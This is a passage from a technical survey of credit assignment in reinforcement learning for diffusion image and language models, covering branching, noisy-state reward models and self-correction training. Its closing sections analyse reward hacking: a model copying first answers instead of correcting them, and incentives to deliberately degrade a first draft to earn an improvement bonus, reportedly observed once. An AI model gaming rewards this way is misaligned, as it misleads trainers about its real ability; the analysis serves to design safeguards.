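| Legible text | 95.8% / 3.46 | 96.9% / 2.76 | 96.5% / 3.48 |
| PickScore | 24.02 / 3.97 | 24.45 / 3.86 | 24.67 / 3.99 |

GenEval scores had little room to improve, and TP-GRPO's clearest advantage is its training speed on PickScore. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, it needed about 700 training steps to match what Flow-GRPO reached after 2,300. It also stayed ahead at equal training time, despite the extra computation needed to complete every state. The comparison doesn't test each step's own gain without the long-term reward, so the improvement could come from either part. TP-GRPO learned faster even though it normalizes each step separately, a choice that slowed down Stepwise-Flow-GRPO.

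### Several endings from one state

Branching measures how likely an intermediate state is to lead to a good output. The trainer saves the state, runs the model to completion from it several times with fresh randomness, and uses the reward model to score only the finished pictures. The average score is an unbiased estimate of the state's value. The same method works for latent reasoning, where a trainer can sample several answers from one latent state.

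Estimating the difference between a green start worth 0.80 and a red one worth 0.90, with a standard error of half that difference, takes about 100 completions of each. Nobody runs that many at every step, so practical methods use a handful of branches, accept noisier estimates and share as much computation among the branches as they can.

B²-DiffuRL, by Hu and colleagues, branches once per run, at the start of the interval of denoising steps being trained. The interval first covers only the last few steps, then grows backward during training until it covers the whole process and the branches share only the starting noise. The model finishes a picture from each branch and scores it. If the best picture scores above average and the worst below, the trainer makes the steps in the interval that led to the best more likely and those that led to the worst less likely. Every step in the interval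 gets equal credit, so the method isolates the effect of a stretch of steps rather than a single step.

Branching from a half-finished picture also helps a model keep its pictures varied. For a prompt such as "a bear washing dishes", cartoons tend to score higher than photographs, and a model trained with DDPO learns to draw only cartoons. Branches that start from the same half-finished picture share its style, so style can't explain why one scored higher. On prompts about animals, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a diversity score of 1.318, which fell to 1.289 with DDPO but only to 1.313 with B²-DiffuRL. B²-DiffuRL prevented less of the loss on other prompts, just a third for colors and a quarter for positions. Its pictures matched unfamiliar prompts slightly better than DDPO's for all three kinds of prompt, and Hu and colleagues report that it needs no extra computation.

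Sampling pictures in a tree gives finer credit. In *TreeGRPO* (2025), the model adds noise and branches only in a few windows and takes deterministic steps the rest of the time, so many pictures share the same beginning. The reward model scores the finished pictures at the tips, and the trainer passes these scores back toward the root, which gives each branch its own advantage. A plain average of the scores at the tips would estimate the value of a branching point, since sampling already produces likely endings more often. TreeGRPO also weights the average by log-probability, which probably introduces some bias.

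*BranchGRPO* (2025) also combines scores from different branches, and acknowledges that how different weightings balance bias and variance needs more analysis. It prunes some branches to save time, and where it branches and what it prunes affect how stable the rewards are.

Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods reports that TreeGRPO trains 2.4 times as fast with no loss of alignment. BranchGRPO improved alignment by 16% over DanceGRPO and cut training time by 55%, and a hybrid version that branches only at critical steps was 4.7 times as fast. Much of this speedup comes from sharing the early steps among many images, so not all of it is evidence of better credit assignment. G²RPO, a simpler method in the same survey, adds randomness at a single step and keeps the rest deterministic. Any difference between two final images must then come from that step, though each choice is again judged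 by one final image rather than an average over several.

Branching also has to be repeated at every step tested. Savani and colleagues calculate that the computation TempFlow-GRPO needs grows with the square of the number of steps, and found that their own method of scoring drafts was about 1.5 times as fast per pass through the data. Even when branching assigns credit for the reward without bias, it doesn't protect qualities the reward leaves out. In the comparison by Tong and colleagues, branching did nearly as well as TP-GRPO on the tasks used in training but produced noticeably lower quality ratings, especially after training to produce legible text.

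### Reward models that read noise

The remaining approach is to train a reward model to score noisy states, which brings back the critic that GRPO had dropped. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (SPO), Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started from pairs of finished pictures that people had compared. They added the same amount of noise to both pictures in a pair, kept the human preference as the label, and trained a reward model to predict it. SPO then draws four candidates for the next state from the same $x_t$, where TailorPO draws two. The candidates with the highest and lowest reward scores are used in a preference loss, and generation continues from a candidate chosen at random. Always continuing from the best candidate, or always from the worst, left the diffusion model worse than before training, probably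 because it was then trained on states it would rarely reach by itself.

Such a reward model is trained on noised versions of finished pictures, paired with verdicts on the finished pictures, so at best it predicts how a noisy state will end rather than judging how it looks now. That prediction applies to a generator that exactly reverses the noising. Adding moderate noise to a red cube never yields a clearly green one, so in the training data a clearly green cube always ends up green. If the prompt asks for a red cube, the reward model will therefore give a clearly green one a low score, even if the real generator turns 80% of such cubes red by the end. Like CoCA's similarity shares, this scoring favors generations that take a direct route to the finished picture.

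*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) objects instead to the assumption that noise preserves the order of preference. If an image won because of its fine detail, heavy noise removes that advantage, and the loser may then look better. Winners are often worse than losers in some respect. In the Pick-a-Pic collection of human comparisons, nearly half of the winners had lower aesthetic scores than the losers, and over 70% scored lower on either aesthetics or agreement with the prompt.

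As an argument about credit, this is not quite convincing. The reward model is trained to predict which intermediate state will lead to the preferred picture, and the final judgment is the right label for that. If noise hides the reason for the preference, a good predictor should give a less confident prediction. Dropping most of the conflicting pairs did raise PickScore from 21.49 to 21.69 and GenEval from 45.7% to 48.4%. But the filter also changed which qualities the reward model scored highly. The strictest version, which kept only pairs whose winner was ahead on every measure, produced the most beautiful pictures but hardly improved agreement with prompts. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a better balance among the qualities being rewarded.

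The same paper introduces LRM, a reward model built from a diffusion model, which can score noisy states without first turning them into pictures. LPO, the training method that uses it, otherwise resembles SPO. The table shows the paper's results for two versions of Stable Diffusion and the training time in hours on an A100 graphics processor, including time spent training the reward model.

| Method | SD 1.5: hours | PickScore | GenEval | SDXL: hours | PickScore | GenEval |
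|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 20.56 | 42.6% | – | 21.65 | 49.4% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 240 | 20.99 | 43.8% | 2,560 | 22.22 | 57.8% |
| SPO | 80 | 21.22 | 40.5% | 234 | 22.70 | 50.5% |
| LPO | 23 | 21.69 | 48.4% | 92 | 22.86 | 59.3% |

Liang and colleagues report more compute for Diffusion-DPO, 384 and 4,800 hours, but the order is the same. SPO mainly makes pictures more attractive and does little to make them match the prompt, as its developers say.

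One reason may be that SPO leaves out the noisiest quarter of the process, where the layout takes shape. When Liang and colleagues included those steps, PickScore fell to 19.77, below the 20.53 they measured for the untrained model. With LPO, by contrast, training on only the five noisiest of its 20 steps gave a PickScore of 21.54, almost the full result, while training on the five cleanest gave no improvement. Assigning credit to the early, noisy steps therefore seems to help most, provided that the reward model can score them accurately.

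*DRM*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, measured how well a reward model predicts human preferences between pictures at different noise levels. The model, also called DRM, is built from a diffusion model and was trained on 1.4 million comparisons. It agreed with human preferences 74.0% of the time on clean pictures, 73.0% halfway through the noise scale and 65.1% three quarters of the way up. Guessing would give 50%. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because even the best possible predictor will make more mistakes when much of the picture is still undecided.

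Their training method, Step-GRPO, draws six candidates from one state, scores each with DRM and normalizes the scores within the six:

$$A^i = \frac{R(x_t^i,c) - \mathrm{mean}\big(R(x_t^1,c),\dots,R(x_t^6,c)\big)}{\mathrm{std}\big(R(x_t^1,c),\dots,R(x_t^6,c)\big)}.$$

All six have the same parent, so subtracting their mean removes whatever earlier steps contributed. If DRM predicted endings exactly, the resulting difference would be a fair estimate of the exact credit, including credit for sacrifices. But dividing by the standard deviation scales trivial differences up to the same size as large ones, as separate normalization does.

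On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, ordinary GRPO with DRM raised the HPSv3 score from 8.95 to 10.07, and Step-GRPO raised it to 10.28. HPSv3 is an outside reward model, and Step-GRPO also scored slightly higher on two other outside models. The step-level credit thus added little to the final quality, but training was about 3.5 times as fast, measured in GPU hours.

Zhang and colleagues also used DRM without training the generator. At each step the generator proposed six candidates and continued from the one DRM scored highest. The HPSv3 score rose from 8.95 to 9.49, while the time per picture rose from 2.9 to 9.8 seconds. Since outside models judged only the finished pictures, DRM's scores for noisy states must have contained some information about how the pictures would turn out.

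## Text that fills in out of order

In a masked diffusion language model, a step consists of choosing which blanks to fill and which words to put there. In the second pass over "Air scatters blue light more than red light", for example, the model predicts a word for each of the six remaining blanks, but the system keeps only "Air" and "red".

Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, write the log-probability of such a step as

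$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\log \pi_\theta(U_t\mid x_t)+\sum_{i\in U_t}\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}^{\,i}\mid x_t),$$

where $U_t$ is the set of positions that the step fills. The sum over words is easy to compute. The term for the positions is awkward, because the system usually keeps the words with the highest confidence, and training can't pass a gradient through a ranking. Kunde and colleagues treat the positions as given and train only the words. The order of writing therefore gets credit only indirectly. If training makes a word more probable, the model's confidence in it rises too, and the system will tend to keep it sooner.

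Computing the probability of the finished text is a bigger problem. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so this probability is the product of each word's probability given the words before it, and one pass through the network gives all of these word probabilities. A diffusion model could have reached the same text in many orders, so the exact probability is a sum over all those orders. Even for a single known order, the calculation takes a separate pass for each step, and Kunde and colleagues put the usual number of steps in the hundreds.

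### One advantage for the whole text

*d1* (2025) introduced diffu-GRPO, which replaces the exact probability with an estimate from a single pass. The trainer takes the finished text $x_0$, masks all of it again, also masks random parts of the prompt, and asks the model to predict every word at once. Oba, Furuta and Okazaki (2026), in *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, write the estimate as

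$$\log \tilde\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\mathbb{E}_m\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\big(x_0^{\,i}\mid c^{(m)},\ \text{all words masked}\big)\right],$$

where $c^{(m)}$ is the prompt with the random mask $m$ and $L$ is the length of the text.

The estimate treats the words as independent, and *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that it misses the correlations between them. Suppose the model writes either "Air scatters blue light more than red light" or "Air scatters red light less than blue light", each with a true probability of one half. The two sentences differ in three words, so the estimate gives each of them a probability of $0.5^3$, or one eighth. It gives the same probability to "Air scatters red light more than blue light", which is false and the model would never write.

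*DACA-GRPO* (Monsefi, Culver and colleagues, 2026) reduces this error by masking only a quarter of the finished words at a time, so that the model predicts each masked word from the other three quarters. Given "more than red light", it will fill the earlier blank with "blue" almost every time. The resulting score is no longer a proper probability, since both true sentences could score close to 1, but it distinguishes the true sentences from the scrambled ones.

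Diffu-GRPO uses the same group comparison as Flow-GRPO and gives every word in an answer the same advantage. The update doesn't use the steps that produced the answer, so it treats two runs that reach the same sentence in opposite orders identically, apart from the random masks on the prompt. With images, equal credit raises or lowers the probability of the steps the model took. Diffu-GRPO instead changes the probability of writing each word when the whole answer is still blank, which is rarely how the model wrote it.

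Diffu-GRPO still improves results. Most experiments in this field use LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and test it with texts of up to 128, 256 and 512 tokens. Averaged over the three lengths, diffu-GRPO raised accuracy from 74.5% to 78.1% on GSM8K and from 31.5% to 36.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 harder math problems. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 18.7% to 33.9%. On small Sudoku puzzles, it rose from 8.0% to 14.1%.

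### Right answers that disappear

Every pass produces a guess for every blank, so an experimenter can read the model's current answer at any step. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Time Is a Feature* and found that LLaDA often predicts the right answer and later drops it, which they call temporal oscillation. In one example, the model predicts the correct answer, 25, at step 55 of 64 but finishes with 2. The lost answer is usually a guess for a position that is still blank, so it can change even though the system never revises a word it has kept.

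On GSM8K with 128 tokens, the model's final answer was right for 68.5% of problems, but it predicted the right answer at some step for 80.5%. So in 38% of the runs that failed, the model had predicted the right answer at least once. With 512 tokens, the gap shrank to about two percentage points on GSM8K but stayed above eleven on MATH500.

The higher figure is inflated because it counts a problem as solved if any one of up to 64 guesses was right. When Wang and colleagues took a vote over the guesses from all steps, giving later ones more weight, accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 70.1%. Many of the lost answers may have been brief, lucky guesses. Others probably came from sound work that a later step spoiled. In those cases, equal credit penalizes the sound words as much as the ones that spoiled the answer. As with the repaired color in the picture of the cube, this error is mostly noise that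 would average out over enough runs, but training uses only a handful of runs per problem.

Wang and colleagues responded by rewarding stability. They group the answers from all $T$ steps by meaning and compute the entropy $H$ of the groups, which is zero if the answer never changes and $\log T$ if every step gives a different one. With $h = 1 - H/\log T$, the combined reward is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] + \frac{h}{\sqrt{h^2+(1-h)^2}}.$$

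A wrong answer that never changes earns $0+1=1$, the same as a right answer reached after the greatest possible fluctuation ($1+0=1$). The stability term thus rewards steps that look finished, because it measures only whether they agree on an answer.

The stability reward alone, with no answer key, raised accuracy on Countdown by an average of 24.7 points, compared with 15.1 points with a reward for correct answers. Gains on GSM8K were at most two points. Stability may help partly because right answers already tend to be more stable. The trained model also writes shorter texts, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these leave less room for oscillation.

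### Answers that come before the reasoning

Diffusion language models can settle on an answer early, sometimes before the reasoning that should support it. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) reports that, in the best case, 99% of instances can be decoded correctly with half the usual steps. *Thinking Diffusion* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images. In one setting, over 30% of final answers appeared before the seventh step, and the model then filled in a rationale around them. This happened less when the models had more steps and more room to write. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where an answer can become permanent while the reasoning that precedes it in the text is still unresolved. Making the model wait before filling a marked answer slot improved accuracy on all three models tested, although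 having a marked slot made early answers more likely.

How early the answer settles depends on the decoding method. In *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) stopped a model trained with diffu-GRPO halfway through its 64 steps on GSM8K and had it fill all remaining blanks at once. It got 24.3% of the answers right, compared with 72.6% after all 64 steps. This is probably because the usual test setup fills the text from left to right in blocks of 32 tokens. Halfway through a 128-token text, the second half, which normally contains the answer, is still blank.

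An answer that appears early complicates credit assignment. Suppose the correct answer becomes permanent at step 6 and the checker reads only that answer. The value of the state is then 1, and every later step has an advantage of exactly zero, whether it adds a sound derivation or nonsense. A policy gradient computed over the actual steps would, on average, neither reinforce nor discourage those later choices.

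Diffu-GRPO assigns credit even to words the model wrote after the answer, because it scores every word as if the model had written it from a blank page. If "six times two" appears more often in explanations written after right answers than in those written after wrong ones, training makes the phrase more likely. The reasoning may read better as a result, but the credit goes to words that accompany right answers without having helped to produce them.

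### Credit for words that settle the rest

DACA-GRPO, the method of Monsefi and colleagues, tries to find the steps that mattered by using the predictions that the system normally throws away. Let $x_k$ be the text after $k$ steps, $M_k$ the positions still masked, and $w_i$ the word that finally ends up in position $i$. When a step turns $x_k$ into $x_{k+1}$, its progress is

$$\delta_k=\frac{1}{|M_{k+1}|}\sum_{i\in M_{k+1}}\Big[\log p_\theta(w_i\mid x_{k+1})-\log p_\theta(w_i\mid x_k)\Big].$$

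The sum covers only positions that are blank both before and after the step, so it measures how much the newly written words helped the model predict the words still missing. Suppose a step writes "red" and leaves "light", "more" and "than" blank. If the probabilities of those three words rise from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average gain in log-probability is 0.71.

The trainer then compares this gain with the gains at the same step in the other runs of the batch. If they average 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the step's score is $z = (0.71-0.31)/0.20$, or about +2. Finally, every word gets the advantage of the whole text, adjusted by the score of the step that wrote it:

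$$\tilde A_i = A\,(1+\lambda z).$$

With an advantage of 1 and a strength $\lambda$ of 0.3, the words from this step get a weight of 1.6, and words from a step that scored −1 get 0.7. In a failed run with an advantage of −1, the weights would be −1.6 and −0.7.

This works quite well for temporal oscillation, in which a run reaches the right answer but later replaces it with a wrong one. A step toward the right answer lowers the model's confidence in the wrong words it will end with, so that step gets a low score and less of the blame than the high-scoring step where the wrong answer replaces the right one.

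Successful runs are more troubling because the score measures growing confidence in the model's own final words, which may be wrong or may rationalize an answer that is already fixed. In the solution about Tyrion's face masks, a step that made the model more confident in writing "two days in a day" would count as progress, and it would earn extra credit because the final answer, 12, is correct.

The score can also change which choices training prefers. Take a choice that succeeds half the time, just like its alternative, so that its advantage is +0.5 or −0.5 and its exact credit is zero. If it scores the same in successes and failures, its average credit stays at zero. If it scores +2 in successes and 0 in failures, the average becomes

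$$0.5\,(0.5)(1.6)-0.5\,(0.5)(1.0)=+0.15.$$

Training then favors choices after which the model is more confident in its words when it is right than when it is wrong. Confidence is often a poor guide to correctness, which weakens the case for this preference. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026), LLaDA's base model filled blanks in encyclopedia text, and its final confidence averaged 0.877 for words that turned out right and 0.819 for words that turned out wrong. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a single wrong token was put into working programs. That token had the lowest confidence in only 9% to 18% of cases, depending on the model.

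Lu's experiments also give evidence of how much a step influences the rest of the text. Masking a fifth of the tokens again midway through the process lowered final accuracy by about 11 points, but nearly all the loss was at the masked positions. Most of the loss was at other positions only when the masking happened near the start. These were short passages with most of the words already given, so longer answers may behave differently. Still, because DACA-GRPO normalizes each step separately, a step in a phase where no step has much influence can score +2 as easily as a decisive one.

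Progress scores alone improved diffu-GRPO by about 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MATH500. The largest gain came on Sudoku with another training method, wd1, where the share of correctly filled cells rose from 34.6% to 70.9% with 512 tokens. With diffu-GRPO, the Sudoku gains were only a few points. On GSM8K with diffu-GRPO, Monsefi and colleagues' better probability estimate alone gave 74.6%, 81.6% and 81.5% at the three lengths, and adding progress scores changed none of these figures. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, adding them lowered the results slightly. Monsefi and colleagues call the two methods complementary, but on these tasks much of the benefit of finer credit may have come from compensating for a poor probability estimate.

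### Comparing completions from two states

To score the steps between two states, Xie and colleagues have the model complete the text several times from each state. Their denoising process reward is the difference in how often the answers are right. This estimates the change in value between the two states, so it measures how much the steps between them helped.

Doing this for every pair of states would be far too slow. In practice, the earlier state is always the blank page, because GRPO has already sampled answers from there. For the later state, the trainer picks one random step $t$ of the run, adds 64 blanks to the words written so far and has the model complete the text. If $\hat V$ is the share of completions with the right answer, then

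$$R_{\text{process}}=\hat V(x_t)-\hat V(x_T),\qquad A^{\text{total}}=A+\mathbf 1[A>0]\;R_{\text{process}}.$$

Suppose half of the answers to a problem are right, so that a successful run has an advantage of +0.5. If 90% of the completions from its midpoint are right, its total becomes 0.9. If only 30% are, it becomes 0.3. Failed runs stay at −0.5, because Xie and colleagues want correctness to remain the main criterion and don't want to reward failures. (As printed, the formula can still punish a success. If 80% of all answers are right but none of the completions from this run's midpoint are, the total is $0.2-0.8=-0.6$.)

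The process reward gives every word in a run the same total, so it does not assign credit to particular steps. Instead, it changes which successful runs count for more. The short version favors runs that become promising early. The original definition adds up the differences for all pairs of states, which multiplies $\hat V(x_t)$ by $T-2t$. That factor is negative in the first half of the process, so early promise *lowers* the reward.

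Surprisingly, both versions beat diffu-GRPO on Countdown, where average accuracy was 33.9% with diffu-GRPO, 53.3% with the short version and 57.6% with all pairs. The timing of progress is therefore probably not the main reason for the gain. The bonus may instead help by giving successes more weight. When $t$ falls close to the end of a successful run, almost every completion is right, so the bonus is about as large as the advantage and the success gets roughly twice the weight. A simple test would be to double all positive advantages without running any completions.

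Outside Countdown the gains were smaller. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 19.6% on Sudoku and from 78.1% to 79.2% on GSM8K. On MATH500 it rose from 36.5% to 36.8%, but fell at two of the three lengths. Each method's reported results come from the best of many checkpoints, so differences of a point or less mean little.

They also tested whether the reasoning had improved by asking GPT-5 whether a user could reach the final answer by following the reasoning in the finished texts step by step. Their model did substantially better than the original LLaDA and diffu-GRPO on Countdown and GSM8K. That is useful to a reader, who needs an explanation that leads to the answer. But GPT-5 saw none of the intermediate states, so a model that fixed its answer at step 6 and then wrote a matching explanation would pass just as easily as one that reasoned first. The short version of the reward could even encourage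 fixing the answer early, because once the right answer is in place, every later state looks promising.

Xie and colleagues also tried scoring the steps directly, using a process reward model that other researchers had trained to judge written mathematical reasoning. They inserted a step marker every 16 denoising steps and averaged the reward model's scores. During training on MATH, the scores rose steadily while accuracy fell. The reward model had been trained on complete reasoning in the normal order, so half-masked text was unlike anything in its training data. For some inputs, it returned no valid number. Its scores also did not depend on the final answer, so the language model could raise them without answering more accurately. A reward based on completions is harder to exploit, because it rises only if more completions end in the right answer.

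DiSPO, a method from Oba and colleagues, assigns credit to particular words. The trainer picks a half-filled text and fills all its blanks twice, drawing both versions from predictions the model has already made. A checker scores the two texts, and training adjusts the model's predictions only for the newly filled words. Both versions start from the same half-filled text, so earlier steps can't explain a difference in their scores. The comparison assumes that the model fills all the blanks at once, although it would normally take many more steps.

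Adding DiSPO to diffu-GRPO raised accuracy from 14.1% to 31.4% on Sudoku and from 33.9% to 53.9% on Countdown. GSM8K rose by 1.8 points and MATH500 by 1.3. Training worked best when most of the selected states were late ones, whereas LPO found that the noisy early steps mattered most for images. This is probably because two quick fillings of a nearly blank text are usually both wrong and get the same score. Across all stages, only 17.8% of states produced fillings with different scores, and the rest gave no training signal. DiSPO also ran at about 40% of the baseline's speed, but it still reached higher accuracy on Sudoku in the same training time.

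### Stepwise advantages and parts of speech

Kunde and colleagues train on the model's actual steps, but using every step would take too much computation. For each run they pick a small number, eight in their GSM8K experiments, where the model's word predictions had the highest entropy, meaning they were the most uncertain. They prove that the error from skipping the other steps is at most proportional to the total entropy of those steps, though the bound may be loose. The selected steps are spread over the whole process, with somewhat more around the middle. Early on, the model fills in only words it predicts with high probability, and by the end few real choices are left.

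They call this method EGSPO, and in its basic form it gives all selected steps equal credit. A second version, EGSPO-SA, adds a stepwise advantage. Before each step, the trainer takes the model's best guess for every blank and scores the resulting text. If $r$ is the final reward and $\hat r_t$ the reward for that guess, the credit for the step, before the usual comparison with the group, is

$$r+\lambda\,(r-\hat r_t).$$

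With $\lambda=0.5$ and a reward of 1 for a right answer, there are four cases.

| Guess before the step | Final answer | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.0 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.5 |

The last row covers temporal oscillation. When a run reaches the right answer and later loses it, the steps taken while the model still had the answer get extra blame, including some that did no harm. This evens out on average because the guess is made before the model chooses what to do at that step, so it can't favor one choice over another. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO lacked that protection, since it credited each step only with the immediate change in the score. EGSPO-SA can make training less noisy, or noisier if the guesses are poor, but apart from the method's approximations, it is meant to reinforce the same helpful steps as equal credit.

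DTCA adjusts each word's credit according to its part of speech. Before training, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) had LLaDA solve problems from MATH and GSM8K and measured how much each newly written word raised the model's confidence at the remaining blanks. They averaged the results by part of speech and turned the averages into weights between 0.8 and 1.2. Verbs raised confidence the most, followed by nouns and names, while articles and prepositions did little. During training, DTCA multiplies each word's advantage by the weight for its part of speech and divides it by the average weight at that step. If a step writes one word with a weight of 1.2 and another with 0.8, the first gets 50% more credit for a good solution or blame for a bad one.

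The table of weights never changes during training, so DTCA gives a good verb the same weight as a bad one. Fixed schedules for early and late denoising steps have the same limitation. The weights may also partly reflect when words are written. Chen and colleagues add up the confidence gains over all remaining blanks without dividing by the number of blanks, so a word written early, when many blanks remain, can receive a larger total. The model writes a large share of its verbs early, which could raise their weight.

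Both papers compare their credit rule with equal credit on the same selection of steps. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three text lengths.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGSPO, equal credit | 84.3% | 36.3% | 82.0% | 92.0% |
| EGSPO-SA, stepwise advantages | 82.2% | 39.0% | 84.1% | 93.8% |
| DTCA with equal credit | 80.8% | 38.9% | not tested | not tested |
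| DTCA | 83.8% | 42.3% | not tested | not tested |

Stepwise advantages helped on both puzzles and on MATH500 but hurt on GSM8K. Kunde and colleagues had expected mixed results in mathematics, where the answer may depend on reasoning the model hasn't written yet, so an early guess is a poor reference. In a puzzle, each step settles part of the solution, so the guesses are more informative.

EGSPO without stepwise advantages, which gives every step equal credit, solved 92.0% of the Sudoku puzzles, while the best published result for *d1*, which uses diffu-GRPO, was 22.1%. One important difference among several is that EGSPO scores each word in the half-filled text where the model chose it, instead of in a completely blank text. That difference can't explain the whole gap, because wd1, which also relies on rough probability estimates, reached 76.4%. On this task, getting the probabilities and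 the training objective right has mattered far more than dividing the credit more finely.

DTCA's gains of about three points are more consistent, but its parts seem to depend on one another. The full method combines weighted credit with a correction that keeps the model's uncertainty from drifting during training. Without that correction, the model trained with weighted credit scored 81.9% on GSM8K with 512 tokens, below the 82.9% it scored before this training. Each MATH500 score has a standard error of about two points because the test has only 500 problems.

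## Rewarding improvement between complete drafts

A noisy image or half-masked sentence is hard to grade, so trainers have to forecast how it will turn out. Some systems instead write a complete answer and then revise it. A checker can grade every draft the same way it grades the final one, so the trainer can reward improvement without forecasting. However, improvement is measured from a first draft that the model also writes, so the model could increase its reward by making that draft worse.

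### Two attempts at one problem

The best-known method of this kind is SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. After the model solves a problem, it is told that there might be an error in its solution, but not whether there is one. It then writes a second solution. In one example, the model must find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first answers 1, then corrects this to 3.

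Without training for it, models are bad at correcting their own answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of the MATH500 problems on its first attempt but only 41.4% on its second, because it made more correct answers wrong than it corrected wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second answer made both attempts more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can earn the same full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct itself or by getting the answer right at first and then copying it with trivial edits. In training, the model learned the second strategy.

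SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. In the first stage, the trainer rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep first attempts close to the original model's, so the model can increase its reward only by revising. In the second stage, the trainer rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$ to the second attempt's reward, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 10. The table shows the results for mathematics and, with the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, for programming.

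| Test and model | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH500, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, original | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In mathematics, revising lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Nearly all of that change comes from spoiling fewer correct answers, and only 1.2 points come from fixing more wrong ones. In programming, most of the change comes from fixing wrong answers. Second-attempt accuracy on MATH500 fell to 61.4% without the first training stage and to 62.6% without the bonus, but with 500 problems these differences are close to the sampling error.

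A successful repair can still contain bad reasoning. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, the integer roots of a polynomial must multiply to 33 or −33. The second solution reaches the correct answer, 14, but it considers five roots whose product is −99 and gives the sum of seven other roots as −11 when they add up to 1. The checker tests only the final answer, so a repair like this would earn the full bonus in training.

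### When a bad first draft pays

Suppose the total reward is the score of the second draft plus twice the improvement. Drafts that score 0.2 and then 1 earn $1 + 2(0.8) = 2.6$, while drafts that score 0.9 and then 1 earn only $1 + 2(0.1) = 1.2$. A model that can reach 1 either way does better by starting badly. (Stepwise-Flow-GRPO avoids this by giving all runs in a group the same first draft.)

Rewarding the first draft as well does not necessarily remove the incentive. The sum of all the rewards in SCoRe's second stage is

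$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2-r_1) = (1+\alpha)\,r_2 - (\alpha-1)\,r_1,$$

so a good first draft counts against the total whenever $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha=10$, two right answers earn 2, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11. If training maximized this sum, a model that knew the answer would gain by getting it wrong on purpose, provided that it then recovered more than 18% of the time.

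SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, as the paper's appendix explains. The first attempt's credit is therefore $r_1$, and the later bonus does not affect it. By the time the model writes its second attempt, $r_1$ is already fixed. After a wrong first answer, the second attempt earns 11 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. After a right first answer, it earns 1 or −10. The difference is 11 in both cases, so the bonus mainly gives the second attempt more weight instead of rewarding progress, and on average it has the same effect as multiplying that attempt's reward by 11.

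If the first attempt also received later rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$, its own score would have a weight of $1-\gamma\alpha$. At $\alpha=10$, that weight is negative for any $\gamma$ above 0.1. Kumar and colleagues tried $\gamma=0.8$, but with $\alpha=1$, which leaves a positive weight of 0.2. The model again learned not to correct itself, but because the weight was positive, this experiment doesn't show what happens when a lower first score increases the total reward.

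The one report of a model exploiting the incentive is in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), which says that degrading the first answer to leave something to correct "has been observed in this codebase". The paper gives no figures and does not say which reward caused it, and there seems to be no published measurement of the effect. The SCoRe results show no clear sign of it. First attempts on MATH500 were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus, and the small drop on HumanEval amounts to about two problems.

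### Protecting the first draft

One safeguard is to anchor the first attempt to a reference model, as SCoRe does in its first stage. This limits how much the first draft can worsen, but also how much it can improve. When Abbasloo and Cheng trained Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe, spending half of the training in the anchored stage, first answers averaged 32.9% across nine benchmarks, compared with 27.0% for the original model and about 37% for their other training methods. The anchor may explain part of the gap between SCoRe and the other methods, though SCoRe's results varied considerably between training runs.

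A trainer can also reward the first draft directly. If this reward is $w$ times the first score, the first draft's total weight is $w-\alpha$, so $w$ must exceed $\alpha$ for a better first draft to raise the total reward. In the example with twice the improvement, adding three times the first score gives 3.2 when the first draft scores 0.2 and 3.9 when it scores 0.9. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) takes a related approach, accumulating discounted rewards from earlier responses to keep the first one from collapsing. It also scores programs by the share of tests they pass, so partial improvements count.

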